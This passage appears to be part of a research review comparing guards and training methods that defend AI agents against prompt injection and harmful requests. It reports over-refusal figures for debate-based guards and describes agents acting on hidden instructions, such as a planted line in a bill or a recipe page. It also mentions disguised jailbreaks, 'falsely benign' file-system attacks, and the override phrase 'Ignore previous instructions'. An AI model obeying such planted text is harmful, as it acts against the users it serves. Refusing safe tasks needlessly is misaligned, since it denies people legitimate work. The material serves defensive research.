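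Changing the policy means changing the examples, which is much faster than fine-tuning. *kNNGuard* (2026), an article by Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports that processing 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes with kNNGuard. Fine-tuning an adapter took 6.97 hours, about 60 times as long. Processing the recommended set of 100 examples took kNNGuard eight seconds. These times exclude choosing and labelling the examples.

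kNNGuard averaged an F1 score of 87.4% across six areas, including medical questions, jailbreaks and prompt injection. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unacceptable with the share of unacceptable prompts that the guard flags. The best fine-tuned guard averaged 82.7%, but Mindgard tested each fine-tuned guard only on the areas relevant to it, so the averages are not fully comparable.

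Long inputs are a problem for the guard, and an agent's trajectory quickly becomes long. Ronchetti measured how often the guard scores a randomly chosen unacceptable input higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance level. For harmful content, the figure fell from 0.78 on short inputs to 0.72 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Adding a second set of long examples raised it to 0.89, again without training.

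The repair worked much less well when the guard had to decide whether an answer followed from a passage. On that task, the measure fell from 0.99 to 0.56, and the best repair raised it only to 0.61. Judging whether an action follows from the user's request may be closer to this task than to spotting harmful content.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are the easiest guards to inspect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) provides a small programming language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, optional conditions and a response. The trigger can be a change in the environment, the moment before an action or the end of the task. The response can be to ask the user, make the model examine its own action, carry out a specified action or stop.

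For the altered bill, a developer could write a rule that runs before any payment, checks whether the payee is on an approved list and prompts the user if it isn't. The rule would work no matter how persuasive the attacker's extra line was. Changing the list would take one edit.

Rules written in advance can still miss most attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested six guards separately on the same household agent. They gave it hazardous instructions disguised with five jailbreak techniques, which are meant to get harmful requests past a model's safety training. With GPT-4o as the planner, the rule-based guard AgentSpec did not intervene in 80.5% of these runs. It reduced the share that ended in harm from 47.7% to 35.6%. Its rules were too narrow rather than too strict, since it wrongly stopped only 3.4% of safe instructions.

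### How MADRA's debate works

MADRA, short for Multi-Agent Debate for Risk Awareness, is an attempt to judge hazards by reasoning instead of rules. It considers a household instruction before the agent makes a plan. The procedure has five steps:

1. Three language models independently label the instruction safe or unsafe, name any hazard and give a reason.
2. A fourth model, the critic, scores and comments on each argument.
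3. If the three debaters agree, the debate ends and their label stands.
4. If they disagree, each debater reads the other arguments, the scores and the comments, and revises its assessment. The critic then scores the new arguments.
5. If they still disagree after the last permitted round, the majority label wins. The critic has no vote.

The critic marks four aspects of each argument from 0 to 100: logical soundness ($L$), identification of risks ($R$), quality of evidence ($E$) and clarity ($C$). The overall score is:

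$$S=0.3L+0.3R+0.3E+0.1C$$

The evidence mark is meant to penalize invented dangers, such as a broken wire that the instruction never mentions. Clarity counts least because a clear argument may still be wrong about the physics.

In one example, the instruction was to put an egg in a microwave and start it. One debater classified this as normal cooking, while the other two flagged that the egg could explode. The critic gave the first argument 48 points and the others 79 and 91. The first debater then changed its answer, and the debate ended after one round of revision.

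The same example shows that the score is less precise than its formula makes it seem. In its second evaluation, the critic calculated 25 × 0.3 as 24.5 instead of 7.5, but the mistake had no effect because the debaters already agreed. The exact weights also seem to matter little. Wang, Zhao and Zhang tried five sets of weights, and the system rejected between 93.2% and 96.1% of unsafe instructions with each set.

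Most debates are short. The debaters agree at the start on 62% of instructions, after at most one round on 77% and after at most two on 88%. The first round is therefore needed for 38% of instructions, the second for 23% and the third for 12%. With a cap of three rounds, the average length is:

$$0.38+0.23+0.12=0.73\text{ rounds}$$

By the end of the third round, the debaters agree on 95% of instructions, and a majority vote settles the rest. Debates average less than one round, but every check still requires the initial assessments and the critic's first evaluation, which come before any revision. On complex instructions, MADRA uses about 5,000 tokens per task.

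### How well the debate works

Wang, Zhao and Zhang compared MADRA with Safety-CoT, a prompt that makes a single model reason about safety before acting. The table gives results for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Unsafe rejected: no defence | Unsafe rejected: safety prompt | Unsafe rejected: MADRA | Safe rejected: no defence | Safe rejected: safety prompt | Safe rejected: MADRA |
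|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 62.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 28.2% |

For most of these models, MADRA's main benefit over the prompt is fewer needless refusals rather than better hazard detection. The exception is Llama-3-8B, which improves greatly on both. But GPT-4o with MADRA still refuses about one in seven safe instructions, while GPT-4o without a defence refuses none.

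In an appendix test of different weights, MADRA rejected between 6.5% and 7.4% of safe instructions. With the standard weights it rejected 6.8%, less than half the 15.3% over-refusal rate in the main comparison. Wang, Zhao and Zhang do not explain the difference, so it is unclear which rate a developer should expect.

Results also vary widely with the models in the debate. The table below shows how some mixed teams performed on SafeAware-VH, a test set that Wang, Zhao and Zhang built from 400 unsafe instructions and 400 safe ones that resemble them. To save money, they ran these tests with the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o.

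| Debaters | Critic | Unsafe rejected | Safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | GPT-3.5 | 93.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 92.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | Llama 3 | 93.0% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek, Llama 3, Qwen | GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek, Llama 3, Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 6.5% |

With the first team, GPT-3.5 was a better critic than GPT-4o-mini, and changing the debaters while keeping GPT-3.5 as critic lowered the rejection rate for unsafe instructions by 26 points. These results do not clearly support Wang, Zhao and Zhang's conclusion that the critic needs to be more capable than the debaters.

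The independent test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, using disguised instructions, found a similar sensitivity. With GPT-4o as the agent's planner, 22.1% of attacks got past MADRA, and the share of attacks that ended in harm fell from 47.7% to 13.4%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 47.9% got past MADRA, and that share fell only from 41.9% to 24.6%.

They suggest that the attacks differed, because some adapt to the planner. But the success rate of one attack that only adds a fictional context to the instruction also rose, from 29.7% to 61.3%. Llama Guard let through almost the same share of that attack in both tests, so the debate probably worked less well with the second model.

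### Does MADRA show that debate is better than training?

Wang, Zhao and Zhang say that fine-tuning "lacks generalization to new environments and requires huge computational costs". They cite Huang and colleagues' work on Safe-Align but did not test Safe-Align or any other agent preference-trained for household safety. Their baselines are unmodified models, planning methods such as ReAct and LLM-Planner, and safety prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test a preference-trained agent either.

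MADRA's results therefore support using debate rather than a single-model safety prompt, but they don't directly compare debate with training. The claim about cost looks too strong, since Safe-Align's preference training took only about an hour on consumer hardware. The claim about new environments may be right, but testing it would require running a trained agent and MADRA on the same unfamiliar tasks.

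MADRA is also weaker evidence for open-ended reasoning than its argument implies. The debaters' prompt lists 12 kinds of danger, including fire, electric shock and spilled liquid but not suffocation, and tells them to treat any hazard outside the list as safe. A developer could add suffocation to the list in a minute, which is a real advantage over retraining, but would first have to anticipate that hazard.

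The prompt also tells the debaters to treat normal use of household items as safe and never to assume the worst. These instructions could explain some of the reduction in over-refusal. A fairer test of debate itself would give a single model the same instructions.

Finally, MADRA and Safe-Align address different failures. MADRA screens instructions and passes the ones it accepts to a planner. "Clean the floor" is a safe instruction, so MADRA should accept it, and the debate would end before the planner produced a plan to pour cleaner straight onto the floor. Safe-Align trains the planner to avoid that kind of mistake.

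A guard that checks each step of the plan could in principle catch it too. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect every planned step and stop the agent if it found a danger. This guard blocked some hazardous tasks but also many safe ones. It made almost no difference on long tasks with a hidden risk, such as those where the agent must turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on.

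## The case for a separately trained guard, and for using both

A developer can also train a second, smaller model to judge an agent's actions, without changing the agent. This guard learns from thousands of labelled examples, as a preference-trained agent does, but like a training-free guard it works even when the agent's model is closed.

One guard can serve many agents, whereas a developer has to repeat preference training for every new model. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) tested their guard on agents built from two models and two software frameworks. Its accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 90.5% across the four combinations, although its training data came from only one of them.

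A developer can also measure a guard's errors separately from the agent's. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 575 mistakes its guard made on five sets of labelled examples. The guard raised 307 false alarms and missed 268 risks. About 44% of the false alarms were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, so the developer knows what kind of example to add. The missed risks had no dominant cause.

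However, an accurate guard does not guarantee a safe agent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* that existing guards detected an average of 58.6% of prompt injections. Of the attacks they detected, the guards stopped fewer than 38%, and the agent finished the user's task in under 3% of cases.

### How StepGuard learns to judge an action

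Guards trained on chat are often poor judges of tool calls. On a set of calls derived from AgentDojo, Qwen3Guard, a content filter with eight billion parameters, correctly flagged none of the unsafe ones. StepGuard, with four billion, classified 95.7% of the calls correctly. Its training data comes from a program called StepGen, which works in five stages:

1. StepGen picks a type of risk and 8 to 15 tools. A language model then plans a task with one designated action where the danger begins.
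2. Language models play the agent and its tools, producing an unsafe trajectory.
3. StepGen keeps everything before the unsafe action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it recognises the risk and carries on with the task safely.
4. StepGen writes a separate, harmless trajectory that uses the same tools.
5. A language model labels every action and explains the label. Automatic checks then discard faulty groups of trajectories, which made up 69% of one large batch.

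For the altered bill, the agent would pay the attacker in the unsafe trajectory. In one safe continuation it would stop, and in the other it would pay only the bill. The harmless trajectory might be an ordinary payment. The guard therefore has to judge what the agent does next, because flagging every payment, or every file that contains a hostile line, would also flag safe behavior.

Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 3,000 of these examples. The resulting guard flagged too many safe examples, correctly classifying 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones.

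They corrected this with reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples. The guard writes eight answers to each example. An answer earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the right type of risk. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r$ with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. The new variant, Balance-GRPO, multiplies $A$ by a weight that depends on which kind of example the guard currently handles worse. If $\Delta$ is its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, the weights are:

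$$\omega_{\text{safe}}=1+\lambda\max(-\Delta,0),\qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}}=1+\lambda\max(\Delta,0)$$

Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 2. They measure $\Delta$ from a target gap, ignore very small differences, and use a second weight to correct for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. If the target is equal accuracy and the guard has the accuracies above, $\Delta$ is −0.218, so safe examples get a weight of about 1.44 and unsafe ones stay at 1. If half the answers to a safe example earn 1 and half earn 0, their values of $A$ change from +1 and −1 to +1.44 and −1.44.

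The adjustment made the guard more useful and only slightly less safe. Replacing ordinary GRPO with Balance-GRPO raised the guarded agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's legitimate tasks from 85.3% to 90.7%, and the attack success rate from 0.9% to 1.2%. The two training stages together took about two hours on four data-centre GPUs.

### StepGuard in use

Before each tool call, the harness sends StepGuard the user's request, the history so far, the proposed action and the list of available tools. StepGuard writes a short analysis of where the action came from, whether it serves the user and what would happen if it ran, then labels the action safe or unsafe. It separately reports whether the context contains a source of risk, because an agent can read a hostile instruction and still act properly.

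If the verdict is safe, the harness executes the call. If it is unsafe, the harness blocks the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, without showing it the guard's analysis. The agent can then propose something else, which StepGuard also checks.

Zheng and colleagues tested this arrangement on AgentDojo, AgentHarm and AgentDyn, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent. AgentDyn is a prompt-injection benchmark with longer tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful. AgentHarm's score for malicious tasks measures how much of the harm the agent completes, with partial credit, so lower is better.

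| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility | AgentHarm: malicious score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B as guard | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard, an earlier trained guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
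| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.9% | 84.5% | 9.0% | 55.0% | – | – |

The most informative comparison is between StepGuard and the untrained guard, because StepGuard started as the same Qwen model. Training cut successful attacks on AgentDojo by about 90% and reduced utility by 2.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that training a guard can be better than just prompting one, at least when the guard is small.

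The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is less clear. Zheng and colleagues state that every method used the same agent, but Meta-SecAlign is a modified Llama model, so it presumably replaced the Qwen agent. Its lower utility may come from the different base model rather than from its safety training.

StepGuard works less well when the user is malicious. On AgentHarm it stopped most of the harm, but the agent also completed far fewer harmless tasks. This may be partly because of the training data, since 63% of StepGen's examples involve instructions hidden in outside content and only 2% involve malicious requests or jailbreaks. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests made a later version better at recognising malicious tool calls. None of these tests used an attacker who adapted to StepGuard.

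### Asking the user

Some actions are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. If the December bill names a payee that the user has never paid before, it may be sensible to ask the user. Safety Sentry therefore chooses whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse.

Chen, Hu and Wang built most of their training data by running agents on real business software, including a code host, a health-records system and a password manager. Two language models labelled each step according to 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements. They then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 7,767 labelled steps.

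The guard gives a probability to each decision. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities of executing, $p_E$, and asking, $p_A$:

$$q_E=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

The guard executes the action if $q_E$ reaches a threshold that the developer sets, and otherwise asks. For example, probabilities of 0.55 for executing, 0.35 for asking and 0.10 for refusing give a $q_E$ of 0.61. The guard would then execute the action at a threshold of 0.5 but ask at 0.68. A hospital and a hobbyist could use the same guard with different thresholds, and neither threshold could override a refusal.

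At a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry made the correct decision for 91.0% of test steps. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the general-purpose models tested, scored 72.7% overall, but it had not been trained on this labelling scheme.

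The guard can also take a user's preferences into account. In one set of tests, the correct decision depended on a short profile of the user, for instance one who was cautious and wanted to confirm irreversible changes. Safety Sentry was right 87.0% of the time with the profile, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These scores measure agreement with labels rather than attacks prevented. Asking the user a question protects them only if they notice the problem and answer correctly, which is less likely when the agent asks too often.

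### Telling the agent what to fix

Sun and colleagues focus on what happens after a guard finds a problem. Their system, TRIAD, uses a nine-billion-parameter guard that directs the agent to proceed, update its plan or refuse. An "update" comes with written feedback on the user's goal, the flaw in the agent's reasoning and the risk. For the altered bill, the feedback would be that the second payment came from the file, not the user, so the agent could drop it and still pay the bill.

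The training label is "update" if an injection has corrupted a legitimate task and "refuse" if the user's own request is harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback for each training example, and the researchers discarded responses that contradicted the label. In use, the agent gets up to three attempts to revise an action, but one is usually enough.

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD with four agent models on Agent Security Bench, which pairs legitimate tasks with prompt injections. The table shows their results averaged across the four models and two attack locations, the user's message and a tool's output.

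| Guard | Attack success | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| TRIAD with the untrained model | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| TRIAD with the trained guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Here training made the guard slightly less safe but much more useful. The untrained model tended to stop the whole task when it detected an attack, while the trained one more often helped the agent work around it. Attacks in the user's message are mainly a stress test. For attacks in tool outputs alone, TRIAD with its trained guard cut their success rate from 69% to 8%.

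The benefit was smaller for an agent that already resisted attacks well. With GPT-5.1, attacks in tool outputs succeeded 27.4% of the time without a guard and 11.4% with one. The attacks used simple, fixed wording such as "Ignore previous instructions", so these results are weak evidence about more skilful attackers. On AgentHarm, TRIAD reduced the average harm score from 47.8 to 13.1, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0–4% to 12.5–19.3%, depending on the agent.

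### Predicting an action's consequences

An action can look harmless when the agent proposes it and cause damage later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other services that depend on the old version break.

SafePred uses a language model to predict both the immediate result of an action and its longer-term effect on the task. The model checks these predictions against written safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, SafePred gives the agent an explanation of the problem and has it revise both the action and its overall plan.

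Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a computer-use benchmark, covering prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. With SafePred, the agent complied with the safety policies on 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, a test of prompt injection in web browsing, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. But SafePred's predictions in these tests came from Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model that the researchers prompted and did not fine-tune, so in the strict sense it was a training-free guard.

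The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter version of the guard on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. With it, the agent complied with the policies on 94% of the same 100 tasks and succeeded on 23%. The training examples and the test tasks both came from OS-Harm, so this isn't an independent test.

The evidence about delayed harm is limited even for the large model. On the 44 tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 41 tasks without SafePred to all 44 with it. Chen, Liao and colleagues list a success rate of 35% on these tasks, but this appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it.

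### Why two defences can be better than one

Developers can use both preference training and a guard. Training can reduce the number of unsafe actions an agent proposes, and a guard can catch some of the rest. The guard doesn't have to be trained. For example, developers can combine DPO with RAG-Pref, a training-free method that adds retrieved examples to the prompt.

How much the second defence helps depends on whether it catches the cases that the first one misses:

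$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{agent fails})\times P(\text{guard fails}\mid\text{agent fails})$$

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The trained agent falls for 10% of them, and the guard alone would miss 20%. If the failures are independent, the guard also misses 20% of the 100 attacks that fool the agent, so 20 attacks succeed, or 2% of the total.

Now suppose that some attacks are harder for both the agent and the guard to recognise. If the guard misses 60 of the 100 that fool the agent, the overall success rate is 6%, three times as high. The guard's error rate is still 20% if it misses 140 of the other 900. A correlation of only one-third between the agent's and the guard's failures produces this result. In the worst case, the guard misses all 100 and adds no protection.

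The guard and the agent are likely to fail on some of the same attacks. Developers may build them from related models, as with StepGuard and the Qwen agent in its tests, or train them on similar attacks. Both may also read the same hostile text. A trained agent already resists some attacks, and those that get past it may be unusually hard to detect.

The last problem makes it risky to estimate the combined effect of two defenses by multiplying their published results. StepGuard let through about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the Qwen agent on AgentDojo. If it did equally well guarding Meta-SecAlign, it would cut that model's attack success rate from 1.9% to about 0.1%. But Zheng and colleagues did not test the combination, and StepGuard may also miss the few attacks that succeed against Meta-SecAlign.

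A fixed rule, such as the approved-payee list, may therefore complement a trained agent better than another language model would, because the rule is unlikely to fail on the same attacks as the agent.

Combining layers can also increase false alarms. If the agent wrongly refuses 3% of safe tasks and the guard blocks 5% of the remainder, users lose 7.85% of their safe tasks. Each check also takes time, from about 0.6 seconds per call for StepGuard to an average of 5 seconds per step for TRIAD.

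### What leading developers report

Some of the most useful figures on layered defences come from Anthropic, which has published attack success rates for the same model with and without added safeguards. The first four rows below come from browser tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and those for Opus 4.8 later. The last column is calculated from the other two.

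| Model and setting | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards | Share of successful attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, browser | 13.8% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 13.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, browser | 12.0% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 73% |
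| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |

The last column estimates the chance that the safeguards fail when the model does. The estimate is rough because an adaptive attacker may use different attacks when the safeguards are on. Unlike the other rows, the Opus 4.6 row measures whether any of 200 attempts succeeded, so a safeguard can stop most individual attempts and still fail on this measure.

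A weak second layer achieves little. Anthropic's older browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, leaving 95% of the successful attacks. The improved safeguards left 18% of them.

Better models also leave less for the safeguards to catch. Anthropic reports that the largest agentic-safety gains in Claude Opus 5, a later 2026 model, were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

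OpenAI also layers its protections against cyber abuse, combining trained refusals with classifiers that check the system's use and monitoring for abuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Prompt injection remains harder to stop in agents than in chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

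A stricter guard raises more false alarms, as Anthropic's classifiers against misuse show. Anthropic can set them to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident that the classifiers would catch real harm. It uses the classifiers alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

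## Training and a training-free guard compared on the same data

Most evidence on agent safety comes from separate studies, each with its own models, attacks and scoring. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) applied DPO and a training-free method called RAG-Pref to the same preference data and tested both on the same harmful requests. The revised version, *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (Halloran, 2026), adds another training method, SafeDPO, and another training-free one, OPAD.

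### Harmful requests that sound harmless

The study concerns agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to tools and data. A tool's maker writes an MCP server, a program that lists the tool's functions and runs them on request. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use the tool. Halloran's agents could use the ten functions of a file server, such as reading, writing, moving and searching for files.

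Someone can do serious damage with access to files alone, and can ask for it without sounding suspicious. Halloran calls a request "falsely benign" if it would lead to harm but has a casual or neutral tone and contains no harmful phrases. One example is a polite request to look through a program's logs because they might contain hints about login details. In earlier work with Radosevich, Halloran found that Llama-3.3-70B refused some attacks but carried them out once the phrase that sounded like hacking was removed.

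A falsely benign instruction can also reach an agent through text it reads. In two demonstrations, Halloran hid one on a web page with a chili recipe, and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on it. In one of them, the model had already described the text as suspicious, but the user had given it permission to perform any actions a search returned.

In the main tests, the model receives each harmful request as the user's own message, so the tests measure whether it refuses a malicious user. They do not show whether it would ignore a hostile instruction in a bill and still pay the bill.

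### The shared examples

Halloran started from a public catalogue of 291,161 security flaws and kept the 34,391 that involved relevant kinds of attack. GPT-4o judged 1,150 of these feasible with the file functions. For each one, it wrote the necessary tool calls and a friendly request that would lead to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the benign requests while playing roles such as a business executive or a college student, and Halloran corrected these by hand.

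| Request | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A fixed refusal | The tool calls that carry out the attack |
| Benign | The correct tool calls | Calls to an opposite tool, such as writing a file instead of reading it |

The training data covers 1,035 harmful and 1,035 benign requests, and Halloran used 4,410 preference pairs in all. The remaining 115 harmful requests form the test set. Five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answered each test request ten times, and the refusal rate is averaged over all answers.

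A small classifier decides whether each answer is a refusal. If it doesn't detect one, a language model checks the answer again. Halloran did not measure whether the answers that weren't refusals would have caused harm. A refusal rate of 40% therefore does not imply an attack success rate of 60%, because a weak model may agree to help and then fail to do the task.

### DPO and SafeDPO

Both training methods start from the preference pairs. DPO applies its standard loss to them.

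SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), is designed for preference data in which people may have preferred an unsafe answer because it was more helpful. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, SafeDPO also subtracts a fixed amount from DPO's scaled margin, so training has to make that margin larger to reach the same loss.

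The preferred responses in Halloran's data are all either refusals or correct answers to benign requests, so SafeDPO has nothing to swap or discard, and only its extra margin can affect the result.

### OPAD and RAG-Pref

OPAD changes how the model picks each token. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, run the model twice at every step, once with a written principle in the prompt, such as an instruction to be harmless, and once without it. OPAD then exaggerates the difference. Leaving out a term for the previous token, the new probability of a token $y$ is proportional to:

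$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the request and the text so far, $c$ is the principle, and smaller values of $\beta$ make the effect stronger. Suppose the only two options are a token that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. The refusal token has a probability of 0.1 without the principle and 0.3 with it. With $\beta$ at 1, its weight is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the other token's is 0.7 × (0.7/0.9), or about 0.54. Normalizing these weights raises the probability of starting a refusal to about 62%.

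Zhu and colleagues assume that the model already has the knowledge to follow the principle but follows it only partly when prompted. They write that a model without this knowledge ultimately needs training.

RAG-Pref leaves the token probabilities alone and changes only the prompt. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the common practice of looking up relevant text and adding it to a model's input. The method has five steps:

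1. An embedding model turns the preferred and rejected examples into vectors, and the software stores them in two separate databases.
2. When a request arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector.
3. The software finds the nearest examples in each database. Halloran used two from each in the safety tests.
4. It adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples as closely as possible and avoid responding like the rejected ones.
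5. The model answers in the usual way.

A developer can do this with a closed model, whereas OPAD needs access to the token probabilities. OPAD also failed to run with one of the five models, Gemma-2-2B.

RAG-Pref retrieves examples from both databases for every request, even an ordinary one to list a folder's contents, without deciding whether the request is harmful. The model has to work out which examples are relevant.

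The 2025 version of the study describes the preferred database as holding benign training samples, while the 2026 version describes it as coming from the full set of preference pairs, which includes refusals. This difference affects how to explain the results, because a database of only benign samples would never give the model a refusal to copy.

### How often the models refused

The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that were refusals.

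| Model | No defence | DPO | SafeDPO | OPAD | RAG-Pref | DPO + RAG-Pref | SafeDPO + RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | – | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 43% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 59% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 44% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 41% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

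No model refused more than 47% of the time after training alone. RAG-Pref led to much higher refusal rates than either training method on four of the five models. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 95% of the time with RAG-Pref and 43% with DPO. Averaged across the five models, the refusal rate was 22% with no defence, 30% with DPO, 33% with SafeDPO and 62% with RAG-Pref. With only 115 test requests, gaps of a few points, such as most of those between DPO and SafeDPO, may be due to chance.

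Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. RAG-Pref alone raised its refusal rate only to 28%, less than either kind of training did, and OPAD raised it to 59%. But RAG-Pref on top of SafeDPO reached 88%. If the trained model and the retrieved examples were two separate checks that failed independently, the combined rate would be:

$$1-(1-0.40)(1-0.28)\approx 57\%$$

The actual result is much higher, so the two methods reinforce each other in this model. They can do this because both act on a single decision by the same model, whereas an agent and an external guard are separate checks.

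Halloran suggests that RAG-Pref prompts a trained model to use what it has already learned, since the retrieved examples come from its training data. A very small model may also be poor at using examples in a prompt until it has learned through training what they have in common. But size does not fully explain the result, because RAG-Pref alone worked well on Gemma, which has only two billion parameters.

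Combining the methods did not always help. For the two DeepSeek models, which learned from a larger model to write out their reasoning, training before RAG-Pref added zero to four points. Adding OPAD to the SafeDPO version of Llama-3.1-8B undid some of the benefit of training, lowering the refusal rate from 45% to 37%.

### One harmful answer in ten

An average refusal rate can understate the risk from a user who repeats a request, so Halloran also calculated a strict rate, which counts a request as refused only if the model refuses it in all ten answers. The strict rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 23.8% with no defence, about 34% with DPO, 73.4% with RAG-Pref and 79.8% with both. With both defences, the model refused 97% of the time on average but failed to refuse about a fifth of the requests at least once.

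The difference was larger for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With RAG-Pref, it refused 64% of the time on average, but its strict rate was 19.3%. Adding DPO raised the strict rate to 24.8%. If every answer had the same independent 64% chance of being a refusal, the strict rate would be about 1%, so the model must refuse some requests reliably and others much less often.

Halloran recommends the strict rate for agents because a single successful attack may give the attacker access to a computer. The strict rate is still a mild test of how well an agent resists a persistent attacker, since each attempt repeats the same words.

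### Why training achieved so little

These results are poor evidence that training in general cannot teach agents to refuse, because Zhang and colleagues' AgentAlign training raised refusals to about 80% or more in models of similar size. The AgentAlign test requests were openly malicious and so probably easier to recognise, but the gap in refusal rates is large enough that Halloran's training recipe is worth examining.

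The rejected responses may be one problem. For a harmful request, the rejected response is a series of tool calls based on GPT-4o's output. DPO can reduce its loss by making that series less likely, even if the model still offers to help in different words. In one of Halloran's examples, the DPO version of Llama-3.2-1B answered the request about the logs by offering to help and asking about the directory structure. It refused only when it was also given the retrieved examples.

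Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe the same weakness in chatbots. Training each model on its own responses, as Meta-SecAlign does, might help here.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, may also have been too low. Halloran trained adapters at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Developers more often use a rate that low to train all of a model's weights, and choose higher rates for adapters.

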